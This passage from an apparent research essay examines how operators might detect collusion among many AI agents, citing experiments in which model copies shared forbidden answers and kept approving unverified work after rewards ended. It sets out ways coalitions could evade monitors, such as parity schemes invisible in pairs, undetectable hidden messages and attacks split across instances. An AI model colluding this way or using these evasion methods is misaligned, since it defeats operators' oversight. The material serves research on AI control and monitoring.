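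Honest copies therefore often make the same choice even when they are trying not to. Using different models reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it. Pairs of different models still agreed 36% of the time when nothing depended on their answers. More reasoning may not change the overlap much. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, giving OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B more room to reason did not clearly improve its coordination and sometimes made it worse.

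In Tan and colleagues' quiz game, copies of a model were able to pass each other forbidden answers because they made the same choices. Each copy had two of the four answers in its notes and could get the other two only from a wiki page where another copy had posted them. The collusion rate is the share of missing answers that copies obtained and used in this way. Averaged over five models, it rose from 17% with two copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. With 128 copies, it ranged from 13% for Qwen3-32B to 93% for Gemma 3 27B.

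More copies make a meeting more likely. Suppose a copy looks for an answer on some page, and each copy that holds the answer has a probability π of having posted it there. If h copies hold the answer and act independently, the probability that at least one has posted it there is

1 − (1 − π)^h.

With a π of 20%, this is 20% for one holder and 83% for eight. The measured rates rise more slowly, because some copies look under titles that hardly any others choose. Tan and colleagues estimated these probabilities from games with two copies and used them to predict larger groups. For groups of up to 16 copies, the median error was at most 2 percentage points, so tests on pairs were nearly enough to predict the results for groups of that size.

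They were not enough to predict collusion in larger groups. With 64 and 128 copies, the median error was 7 points, and three of the five models colluded clearly more than predicted. Copies in a large group behave differently because they read pages on which many others have already written. To check this, Tan and colleagues put a page from a game with 64 copies of Gemma into games with two copies. The share of copies that later posted an answer of their own rose from 20% to 63%.

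Mixing models made collusion less common. Copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma prefer different titles, so two copies drawn at random from an even mix choose the same title about 26% of the time, compared with an average of 47% for the two models on their own. All 11 mixes of these models colluded less than the weighted average of single-model groups of the same size. The gap was 15 points for an even mix of four copies but only 6 points for an even mix of 16, because copies of the same model still tend to choose the same title. Mixing is not a general remedy. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that it did not fix the underlying problems in teams directed by an orchestrator, including errors that the agents shared.

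Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model, so an operator who counts types by model alone would miss their effects. Sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the prompt included the sentence that forbids sharing answers, but did so in 55% of cases when it was left out. Telling Gemma's copies that the others were "copies of you", rather than just other instances of the same agent, raised the collusion rate by 18 percentage points in groups of four, but by less than 5 in groups of 16 or more.

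### Auditing by sampling

When there are too many combinations to test, an operator can test a random sample. For each test, the operator draws the number of agents and their models, prompts and tasks from the mix expected in deployment, then checks in a fresh, isolated run whether any of the agents collude. If groups drawn this way collude with probability p, the probability that n independent tests all find no collusion is (1 − p)^n. For a p of 1% and 300 tests, this is 4.9%, so an operator who finds no collusion in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n such tests is about 3/n.

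This calculation does not depend on the number of possible coalitions, because the operator is estimating a rate, whereas random tests were useless for finding a single guilty coalition among the billion that 30 agents could form. A rate below 1% still allows rare exceptions, and the operator does not learn which groups they might be.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation method made no errors in a test on 20 components, but its error rate could still be as high as 13.9%. A "clean" test of a group of agents means only that the monitor detected nothing. If the monitor catches 38% of collusion, the upper limit on the collusion rate after 300 clean tests is 2.6%, compared with 1% if it catches every case. At a rate of 1%, an operator that runs 10,000 groups a day could have 100 cases of collusion a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety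 Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures grows in proportion to use. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 clean tests.

The operator doesn't have to choose the number of tests in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that maintains an upper bound on the probability that the next test will reveal a new failure. Testing stops when the bound falls below a chosen level. This suits an operator that has already found some forms of collusion and wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal another.

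These guarantees apply only to the distribution from which the operator drew the tests. Suppose agents collude only after reading a certain phrase, which one group in 100,000 encounters. The chance that 300 tests include such a group is 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that if harm is rare enough relative to the number of tests an evaluator can run, a clean result cannot be informative evidence of safety, no matter how varied the prompts are.

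If agents recognise a test and behave well because of it, the results reflect only how they behave under test, and running more tests of the same kind does not help. This is a particular concern with copies of one model, because if one copy can recognise a test, the others probably can too.

Deployment may also differ from the tests in ways that seem harmless. Tan and colleagues saw no collusion in 100 games with two copies of Qwen3-32B, but with 128 copies the collusion rate was 13%. The games without collusion were good evidence about pairs but weak evidence about large groups. An operator that reports a clean audit should therefore state how it drew the groups and what it counted as collusion. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies the same requirement to any reported count of failures.

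### What keeps collusion going

Short tests can also miss what agents pick up over a long deployment. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined what sustains collusion once it has started. Two copies of a model each check a piece of code, then approve or reject each other's work. The task is adapted from one by Shi and colleagues in which agents approved work they could not check properly. The rules allow an agent to approve only if it has seen its partner's complete log. The logs run to at least 2,000 characters and the agents can send only 200 at a time, in two rounds, so they can follow the rules only by rejecting. But the agents earn 10 points whenever their verdict on the partner's work is correct, which usually favours approval.

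Cahyono counts an episode as collusion if both agents approve. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and restarted from it several times, changing one thing each time. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models and 1,325 runs in all. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents approved.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
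|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced by a fresh copy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

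Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, but once collusion had started, it could continue without the reward. Deleting part of the memory often did not stop it. Collusion ended reliably when Cahyono wiped both memories or when the agents could send complete logs. With complete logs, former colluders approved only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

The last row doesn't show that the two agents behaved differently. The fresh copy never approved unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded, but its partner still approved such work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to approve it too. GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with one former colluder and in 2 of 15 runs with two fresh agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek's fresh pairs began to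 collude so readily that a former colluder could make no difference. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from another model.

### Whether to monitor agents or coalitions

After the replacement, a monitor that looked only for pairs approving each other's work would have reported the problem solved, while one that checked each agent separately would have found an agent still breaking the rule in most of its verdicts. This favours monitoring individual agents rather than pairs, which in a population of 1,200 means only 1,200 things to monitor.

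An agent here is a particular instance with its memory, not the model. Fresh copies had the same weights as the colluders but followed the rule, so an operator can't tell from testing one instance whether the others collude. The operator can check any agent that has worked with a known colluder for the same habit, and wipe that agent's whole memory if necessary. If the population shares a wiki, its pages may also need to be checked and wiped, since copies of Gemma changed their behaviour after reading what others had written.

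The habit in this experiment was visible in a single agent's verdicts, though harmful work that agents split among themselves may not be. An agent with a bad habit may also be acting alone. It makes sense to test individual agents first, and to test combinations only where the harm depends on several agents acting together.

Cahyono's results may overstate how persistent collusion is. The saved histories came only from pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that are slower to start might also be quicker to stop. Cahyono regards accepting a summary as a reasonable response to a rule that was impossible to satisfy. Agents that continue after learning that the reward has ended are harder to excuse. Each run also had only two agents, and so only one possible coalition. The experiment is therefore evidence about what sustains collusion, but not about how hard it is to find colluders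 in a large population.

### Scores that rise and fall together

Suspicion scores are less informative when copies react alike to the same document. Suppose each score has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ. Each score is then like the sum of a part common to all the copies, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n scores reduces only the second part, so the variance of the average is

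σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses an equivalent formula for human ratings. If the scores of 1,200 agents have a standard deviation (σ) of 1 and a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.03 if the scores were independent. That average is about as precise as the average of 10 independent scores, and the same would be true with a million copies.

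This removes most of the advantage of adding up all the scores to detect a very large coalition. With 700 colluders among 1,200 agents, each colluder's score must rise by about 1.6, instead of 0.15, to set off an alarm at three standard deviations.

Comparing a group with everyone else avoids the problem, because the common shift cancels. If the operator knew which 700 agents to compare with the other 500, a rise of about 0.17 would be enough. The operator usually has to search for the group, but the common shift still cancels.

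But the contrast fails if every agent colludes. This is more plausible for copies than for a mixed population, because the same prompt can lead all the copies to the same decision. If they all collude, the operator can only compare the average with its normal level. In this example, the average would have to rise by about 0.95 to set off the alarm, and adding more copies would barely lower that figure.

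Cahyono's replacements suggest a way around this. A fresh copy placed among long-running agents had the same weights and task but none of their history, and its refusals made its partner's approvals stand out. An operator could add a few such copies as a reference group. These copies would not help if the model's weights led every copy to collude from the start, and they might stop being honest as they learned from the others.

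### Monitors that share mistakes

The same formula limits what an operator gains by having many copies of a model read the same transcript. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, then pooled the estimates as if they were independent. The 95% interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading of one memo, but with 32 readings of the same memo it was much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. The errors of separate readings had a correlation of about 0.72. Bara's formula implies that, at that correlation, even an unlimited number of readings would reduce the error variance by only about 19%.

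Monitors built on different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model do, but they still share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

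A larger panel barely helps, because it can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which limits a panel to the equivalent of 1.9 and 2.9 independent judges respectively. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. Judges also tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they shared some of those models' mistakes.

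These experiments tested reading and factual questions, and the correlation may differ when models look for collusion. But an operator should not treat approvals of a transcript by ten monitors as ten separate pieces of evidence. Bara's results suggest that adding new evidence helps more than adding readers. When 16 readings came from 16 separate memos instead of one, the interval contained the true revenue 93% of the time. For a population of agents, a record of network traffic or a measure of the agents' results may therefore add more than another copy reading the same messages.

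## Coalitions that remain hard to find

Some coalitions could stay hidden even from an operator who combines messages, network traffic and results. The records may contain no sign of the collusion, or the monitor may turn them into scores that leave the evidence out. The records may also contain evidence sufficient to identify the colluders that no known program can find in a reasonable time. The number of possible coalitions matters most in this last case.

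### A fully linked group in a dense graph

A clique is a group in which every member has a link to every other. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try, and nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying them all. The fast search for the densest group does not help, because it looks for the most links per member, and a large, loosely connected group can easily have more links per member than a clique.

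Fortnow's example concerns the worst case, in which a method has to work on every graph. Typical graphs may be easier, so researchers also study the planted clique problem, which Kunisky and Mao (2026) describe as a central benchmark in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. In a version with 10,000 agents, a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked. Then k agents are chosen, and every missing link between them is added. The monitor sees only the finished graph and has to decide whether it contains a planted clique and, if so, which agents belong to it.

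The clique becomes visible once it is larger than any the coin tosses would produce. In a large population of n agents, the largest chance clique has about 2 log₂ n members, or 27 for 10,000 agents. A group of 27 has 351 pairs, so the probability that chance links them all is 2^−351. There are about 10^80 such groups, so the expected number of chance cliques of this size is about 2 × 10^−26. For 10,000 agents, the formula somewhat overestimates the size needed, and a direct calculation shows that even a clique of 22 would be suspicious.

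Fast methods can only find much larger cliques. The simplest one counts each agent's links. An honest agent has about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. Belonging to a clique of 27 adds about 13 links, which is too few to distinguish from normal variation. Belonging to a clique of 300 adds about 150, or three standard deviations, so the members begin to stand out. Methods that analyse the whole pattern of links can find cliques on the order of √n members, where √n is 100 here. A very fast one from 2015 needs only about 0.61√n, or 61 members.

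Each time the clique size is halved, Kunisky and Mao's own methods take roughly n times as long to find the clique. A polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, can therefore find a clique that is any fixed fraction of √n. But √n grows much faster than log n, so as populations grow, so does the range of sizes at which a clique is detectable in principle and no known polynomial-time method can find it.

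For 10,000 agents, brute force can still find groups too small for the fast methods alone. The program first guesses a few members, an idea Kunisky and Mao credit to a 1998 paper by Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov. Suppose it picks four agents at random that are all linked to each other. About once in 380 million attempts, all four belong to a planted clique of 27. The other 23 members are then linked to all four, but only about 620 honest agents are, so the program now has to find 23 colluders among about 650 agents. Since 23 is above 0.61√650, which is about 16, the fast methods have a good chance of finding them, although their guarantees strictly apply only to very large graphs. If each attempt took a hundredth of a second, one processor would need about six weeks on average, and a hundred processors would need less than half a day.

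With a million agents and a clique of 40, the program would have to guess about ten members, which would take around 10^31 attempts. The planted clique is therefore a serious obstacle in populations much larger than 10,000, while in smaller ones it mostly adds computation.

Populations in which half of all pairs exchange messages are also unusual, and sparser graphs are easier to search. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has exchanged messages with about 100 others, chosen at random, and ten colluders have all written to each other. Any two colluders then have the other eight as common contacts, while two honest agents have only one on average. By chance, about five linked pairs of honest agents would have eight or more common contacts, compared with 45 pairs of colluders, so counting common contacts exposes the group. But colluders can pass messages along a chain instead of all writing to each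 other, or they can use a busy shared page that links everyone to everyone, as the message board did in July 2026.

### Whether a faster method could exist

Nobody has proved that planted cliques are hard to find. The main evidence that they are, apart from decades of failed attempts, is that researchers have proved that several broad families of methods fail when the clique is smaller than about √n. According to Kunisky and Mao, these include a standard form of random local search, methods that use only averages over the data, and methods that calculate simple polynomials of the links. For a fourth family, based on a hierarchy of optimisation problems, the proofs do not cover a small part of that range. Cryptographers take the evidence seriously enough to build on it. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) bases an encryption scheme partly on the assumption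 that even methods allowed somewhat more than polynomial time cannot detect a planted clique much smaller than √n.

Events in 2026 show that such assumptions can fail. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces an old note that lists reasons for believing two well-known hardness conjectures. The first reason is that many people had tried and failed to refute them, with the warning that this is not mathematical evidence. One conjecture was about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other was about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted both. An AI model supplied the crucial idea, according to *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (Aaronson, 2026).

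Later in October, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. The hypothesis had implied that trying all groups of size k is essentially the best way to find a clique of that size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that such consequences have lost one argument in their favor but may still be true, since nobody has disproved them.

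None of this gives a monitor a useful shortcut. For a million numbers, Williams's exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 would save about 1% of the time, before allowing for overhead. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow wrote on 3 December 2026 that the more general question of P versus NP was still open. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not settle the planted clique problem, because the proof would concern worst-case inputs and a planted clique is hidden in a random graph.

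### Colluders who look independent in pairs

A coalition can also hide by making every smaller group within it look innocent. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each approve or reject a proposal in every round. A and B each toss a coin to decide, and C then chooses so that the number of approvals is even. The four possible results are equally likely.

| A | B | C | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | 0 |
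| Approves | Approves | Rejects | 2 |
| Approves | Rejects | Approves | 2 |
| Rejects | Approves | Approves | 2 |

Suppose three agents coordinate so that the number of approvals in each round is always even. Each agent can still approve half the time, and any two can still agree half the time, as independent agents would. A monitor that checks agents one at a time or in pairs therefore finds nothing. Checking all three together would reveal the pattern, because three independent agents would give an odd number of approvals in half the rounds.

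The same method works for ten colluders among 1,200 agents if nine of them each choose 0 or 1 at random and the tenth chooses whichever makes the total even. Any nine of the ten look independent, so a monitor cannot start from a suspicious pair and add members. A guess that includes nine of the colluders looks no better than one that includes none, just as a password with one wrong character is rejected like any other wrong password.

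Identifying them takes little evidence, because the number of rounds needed again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate groups. There are about 2^80 groups of ten, and an innocent group has an even total in only half the rounds, so each round eliminates about half of the remaining candidates. After 80 rounds, about one innocent group is left on average. After 20 more, the chance that any is left falls to about one in a million.

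To find the group without trying all the candidates, let x_i be 1 if agent i approved in a given round and 0 if it did not, and let s_i be 1 if agent i belongs to the coalition and 0 if it does not. Each round then gives the monitor one equation:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₂₀₀x₁₂₀₀ = an even number.

The monitor knows every x and has to find every s. Gaussian elimination solves such equations by combining them to remove one unknown at a time. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), its running time is proportional to the number of equations times the square of the number of unknowns. For 1,200 agents this is about two billion steps, which take a few seconds. But elimination needs about 1,200 rounds rather than 80 because it doesn't use the fact that only ten agents collude.

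With only 100 rounds, a program can use a slower shortcut by listing all 2 × 10^13 groups of five and recording whether each group's total was odd or even in each round. If two groups with no members in common have identical records, their combined total is always even, so together they are the ten colluders. Sorting that many records would take a large computing cluster, but it is far easier than checking 10^24 groups of ten.

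The operator also has to know which behaviour to record. If the pattern could be in any of a thousand kinds of choice, about ten more rounds would provide enough evidence, but the program would have to repeat the search for each kind.

### What noise changes

If the colluders sometimes slip, so that their total is even in only 90% of rounds, the evidence needed to identify the ten rises from about 80 rounds to about 150. But elimination stops working, because it combines so many equations that one wrong equation can spoil the answer. The chance that 1,220 rounds contain no wrong equation is about 10^−56. If the colluders slipped only once in a thousand rounds, the chance would be about 30%, and the monitor could try different sets of rounds until one gave an answer.

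Computer scientists call this problem learning parity with noise. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) defines it as finding unknown yes-or-no values from equations of this kind, each true with a fixed probability between one half and one. *On Learning Parities with Dependent Noise* (2024) reported that nobody knew a polynomial-time method for solving it, even for noise levels that shrink towards zero as the number of unknowns grows.

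*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes that the problem is more tractable when only a few of the unknowns matter, which here means a small coalition. Trying every group of ten counts as polynomial time, since the number of groups among n agents grows no faster than n^10, but for 1,200 agents it would still take millions of years. If the coalition could have any size, about 2,300 noisy rounds would contain enough evidence to identify it, but no known method would find it in a reasonable time.

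No published method seems to have changed this by early December 2026, despite the year's upheavals in complexity theory. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), from August, still assumes that no polynomial-time method exists. In June, *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (2026) strengthened the case for hardness at low noise by linking it to worst-case problems about error-correcting codes. Anthropic's AI-generated results on encryption, released at the end of November, concern lattices, a different mathematical structure. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers found no new way in these results for conventional computers to break widely used lattice-based encryption.

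There is less reason than a year ago, though, to be confident that noisy parity is hard. In October, Aaronson noticed that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the hundreds of problems OpenAI had just solved, and he heard that AI companies had begun discreetly testing whether their models could break important cryptographic methods. A fast method could therefore exist without being public.

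Training a neural network as a monitor does not solve the problem and may make it worse. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, explains that gradient-based training cannot solve such parity problems in polynomial time. This kind of training repeatedly calculates which small changes to the network would reduce its errors, then makes those changes. Since a nearly correct coalition looks no better than a wrong one, the calculation reveals almost nothing about which agents belong to the coalition. A learned monitor could therefore fail even on noiseless data, where elimination would find the coalition in seconds.

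### Testing every group for independence

The parity calculations assume that the monitor knows what pattern to look for. A more general monitor would test whether the agents in every group of k act independently of one another, whatever form the dependence might take. In 2007, Noga Alon and colleagues proved that, for a fixed k, the number of observations this test requires grows at least as fast as n^((k−1)/2), where n is the number of agents. Leaving out constant factors, 1,200 agents would require about 1,200 observations for groups of three and about 10^14 for groups of ten.

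Eighty rounds were enough in the parity example because the dependence was as strong as it could be and concentrated in a single group. A general test must also detect populations in which a huge number of groups each deviate very slightly. If the operator ignores small deviations within each group, the number of observations needed grows only in proportion to k log n, but computing time may then become the obstacle. Alon and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time test for groups of about log n agents would contradict a conjecture that hidden cliques are hard to find.

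### Messages that leave no evidence in the text

All of these searches rely on records that look different when agents collude, but collusion through hidden messages might leave no such difference. As Mohsin and Rahman note, Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues showed in 2022 that a hidden message can, in theory, be impossible to tell from ordinary text. Rose and colleagues cite 2024 work by Motwani and colleagues showing that leading models can hide information in natural-sounding text, although such text may still be distinguishable from ordinary text.

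If colluding agents produce every possible text exactly as often as honest agents do, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every text and every coalition. Taking the highest ratio, averaging the ratios, or multiplying them over a thousand rounds still gives 1. Even a computer that could compare all 10^361 coalitions of 1,200 agents would do no better than guessing. The number of coalitions makes no difference in this case, because the text would provide no evidence of collusion even if a monitor had only one pair of agents to check.

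An operator could have another model reword every message to try to destroy hidden content. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording did not always remove it.

The theoretical result applies only to the text. A hidden message that changes an agent's behavior may still show in that agent's activations, tool use or the results of its work. Rose and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor activations as well as transcripts.

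### Scores that leave the evidence out

A monitor can also throw away evidence that the records contain. In the three-agent parity example, any score calculated from one agent's approvals is useless, while the joint record reveals the group within a few rounds. With only single-agent scores, the ranked scans would find nothing even if they searched every coalition perfectly, because calculating the scores discards the relevant information.

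Something similar can happen with ordinary attacks. Mohsin and Rahman describe an experiment in which Makins and colleagues (2026) split an attack among several instances of a model. The attack got past monitors that checked one instance at a time, unless the defender knew which instances belonged together. An operator who assigned the instances to a team has that information. If the instances found each other without permission, the operator has to work out the grouping first, and a large number of candidate groups can seriously hinder that.

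Activation probes can fail by responding to the wrong thing, such as an instruction to collude. Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in AcMAS, a different kind of detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that had received the same instruction and refused. They also cite a finding that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes. A better sensor might help with these failures, but faster search would not.

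### Whether colluders leave simpler traces

Planted cliques, noisy parities and perfectly hidden messages are extreme cases. Besides avoiding one kind of test, real colluders have to find each other, agree on a scheme and change an outcome, and any of these steps may leave an easily noticed trace. Ten agents whose approvals always add up to an even number do no harm by that alone. To profit or cause damage, they must use the pattern to affect something, and the operator may see the effect without detecting the pattern.

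The known incidents support this reply. The agents in the July 2026 incident found each other through notes on a shared server, discussed their plans openly and set off several alarms. In Tan and colleagues' quiz, a copy could pass on an answer only by posting it on a page that anyone could read. Changing an outcome can also expose collusion. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a rule based only on the votes identified successful collusion almost perfectly. Even hiding messages may require preparation that an operator could notice, since the models in one study that Rose and colleagues cite used coding tools and resources for coordinating.

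But each step can also be hard to detect. Copies of one model may not need to search for each other or discuss a scheme, because they tend to make the same choices without contact. Rose and colleagues cite evidence that simple forms of hidden communication can emerge from badly designed training incentives. Agents that learned a scheme in training would not need to agree on it in messages the operator could read.

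Collusion may show up in the outcome too late, or not at all. The voting rule worked only after the vote, and in most attempts no colluder had publicly argued for the target option beforehand. The rule also requires knowing which option the colluders want. In Nakamura and colleagues' hospital task, some coalitions benefited themselves while the overall result stayed normal.

Having several chances to catch a coalition helps less if the same coalitions are careful every time. Suppose a monitor has a 50% chance of noticing each of the three steps. If the chances are independent, it catches 87.5% of coalitions. But if half the coalitions are careless enough to be noticed at every step and the other half are careful enough never to be noticed, it catches only 50%, and it misses the most capable ones.

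The known incidents probably overrepresent careless coalitions, so the reply is strongest for agents that make little effort to hide. It could weaken as training changes what agents write down. Rose and colleagues cite research showing that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile under optimisation pressure, such as when training rewards a model for reasoning that the monitor does not flag.
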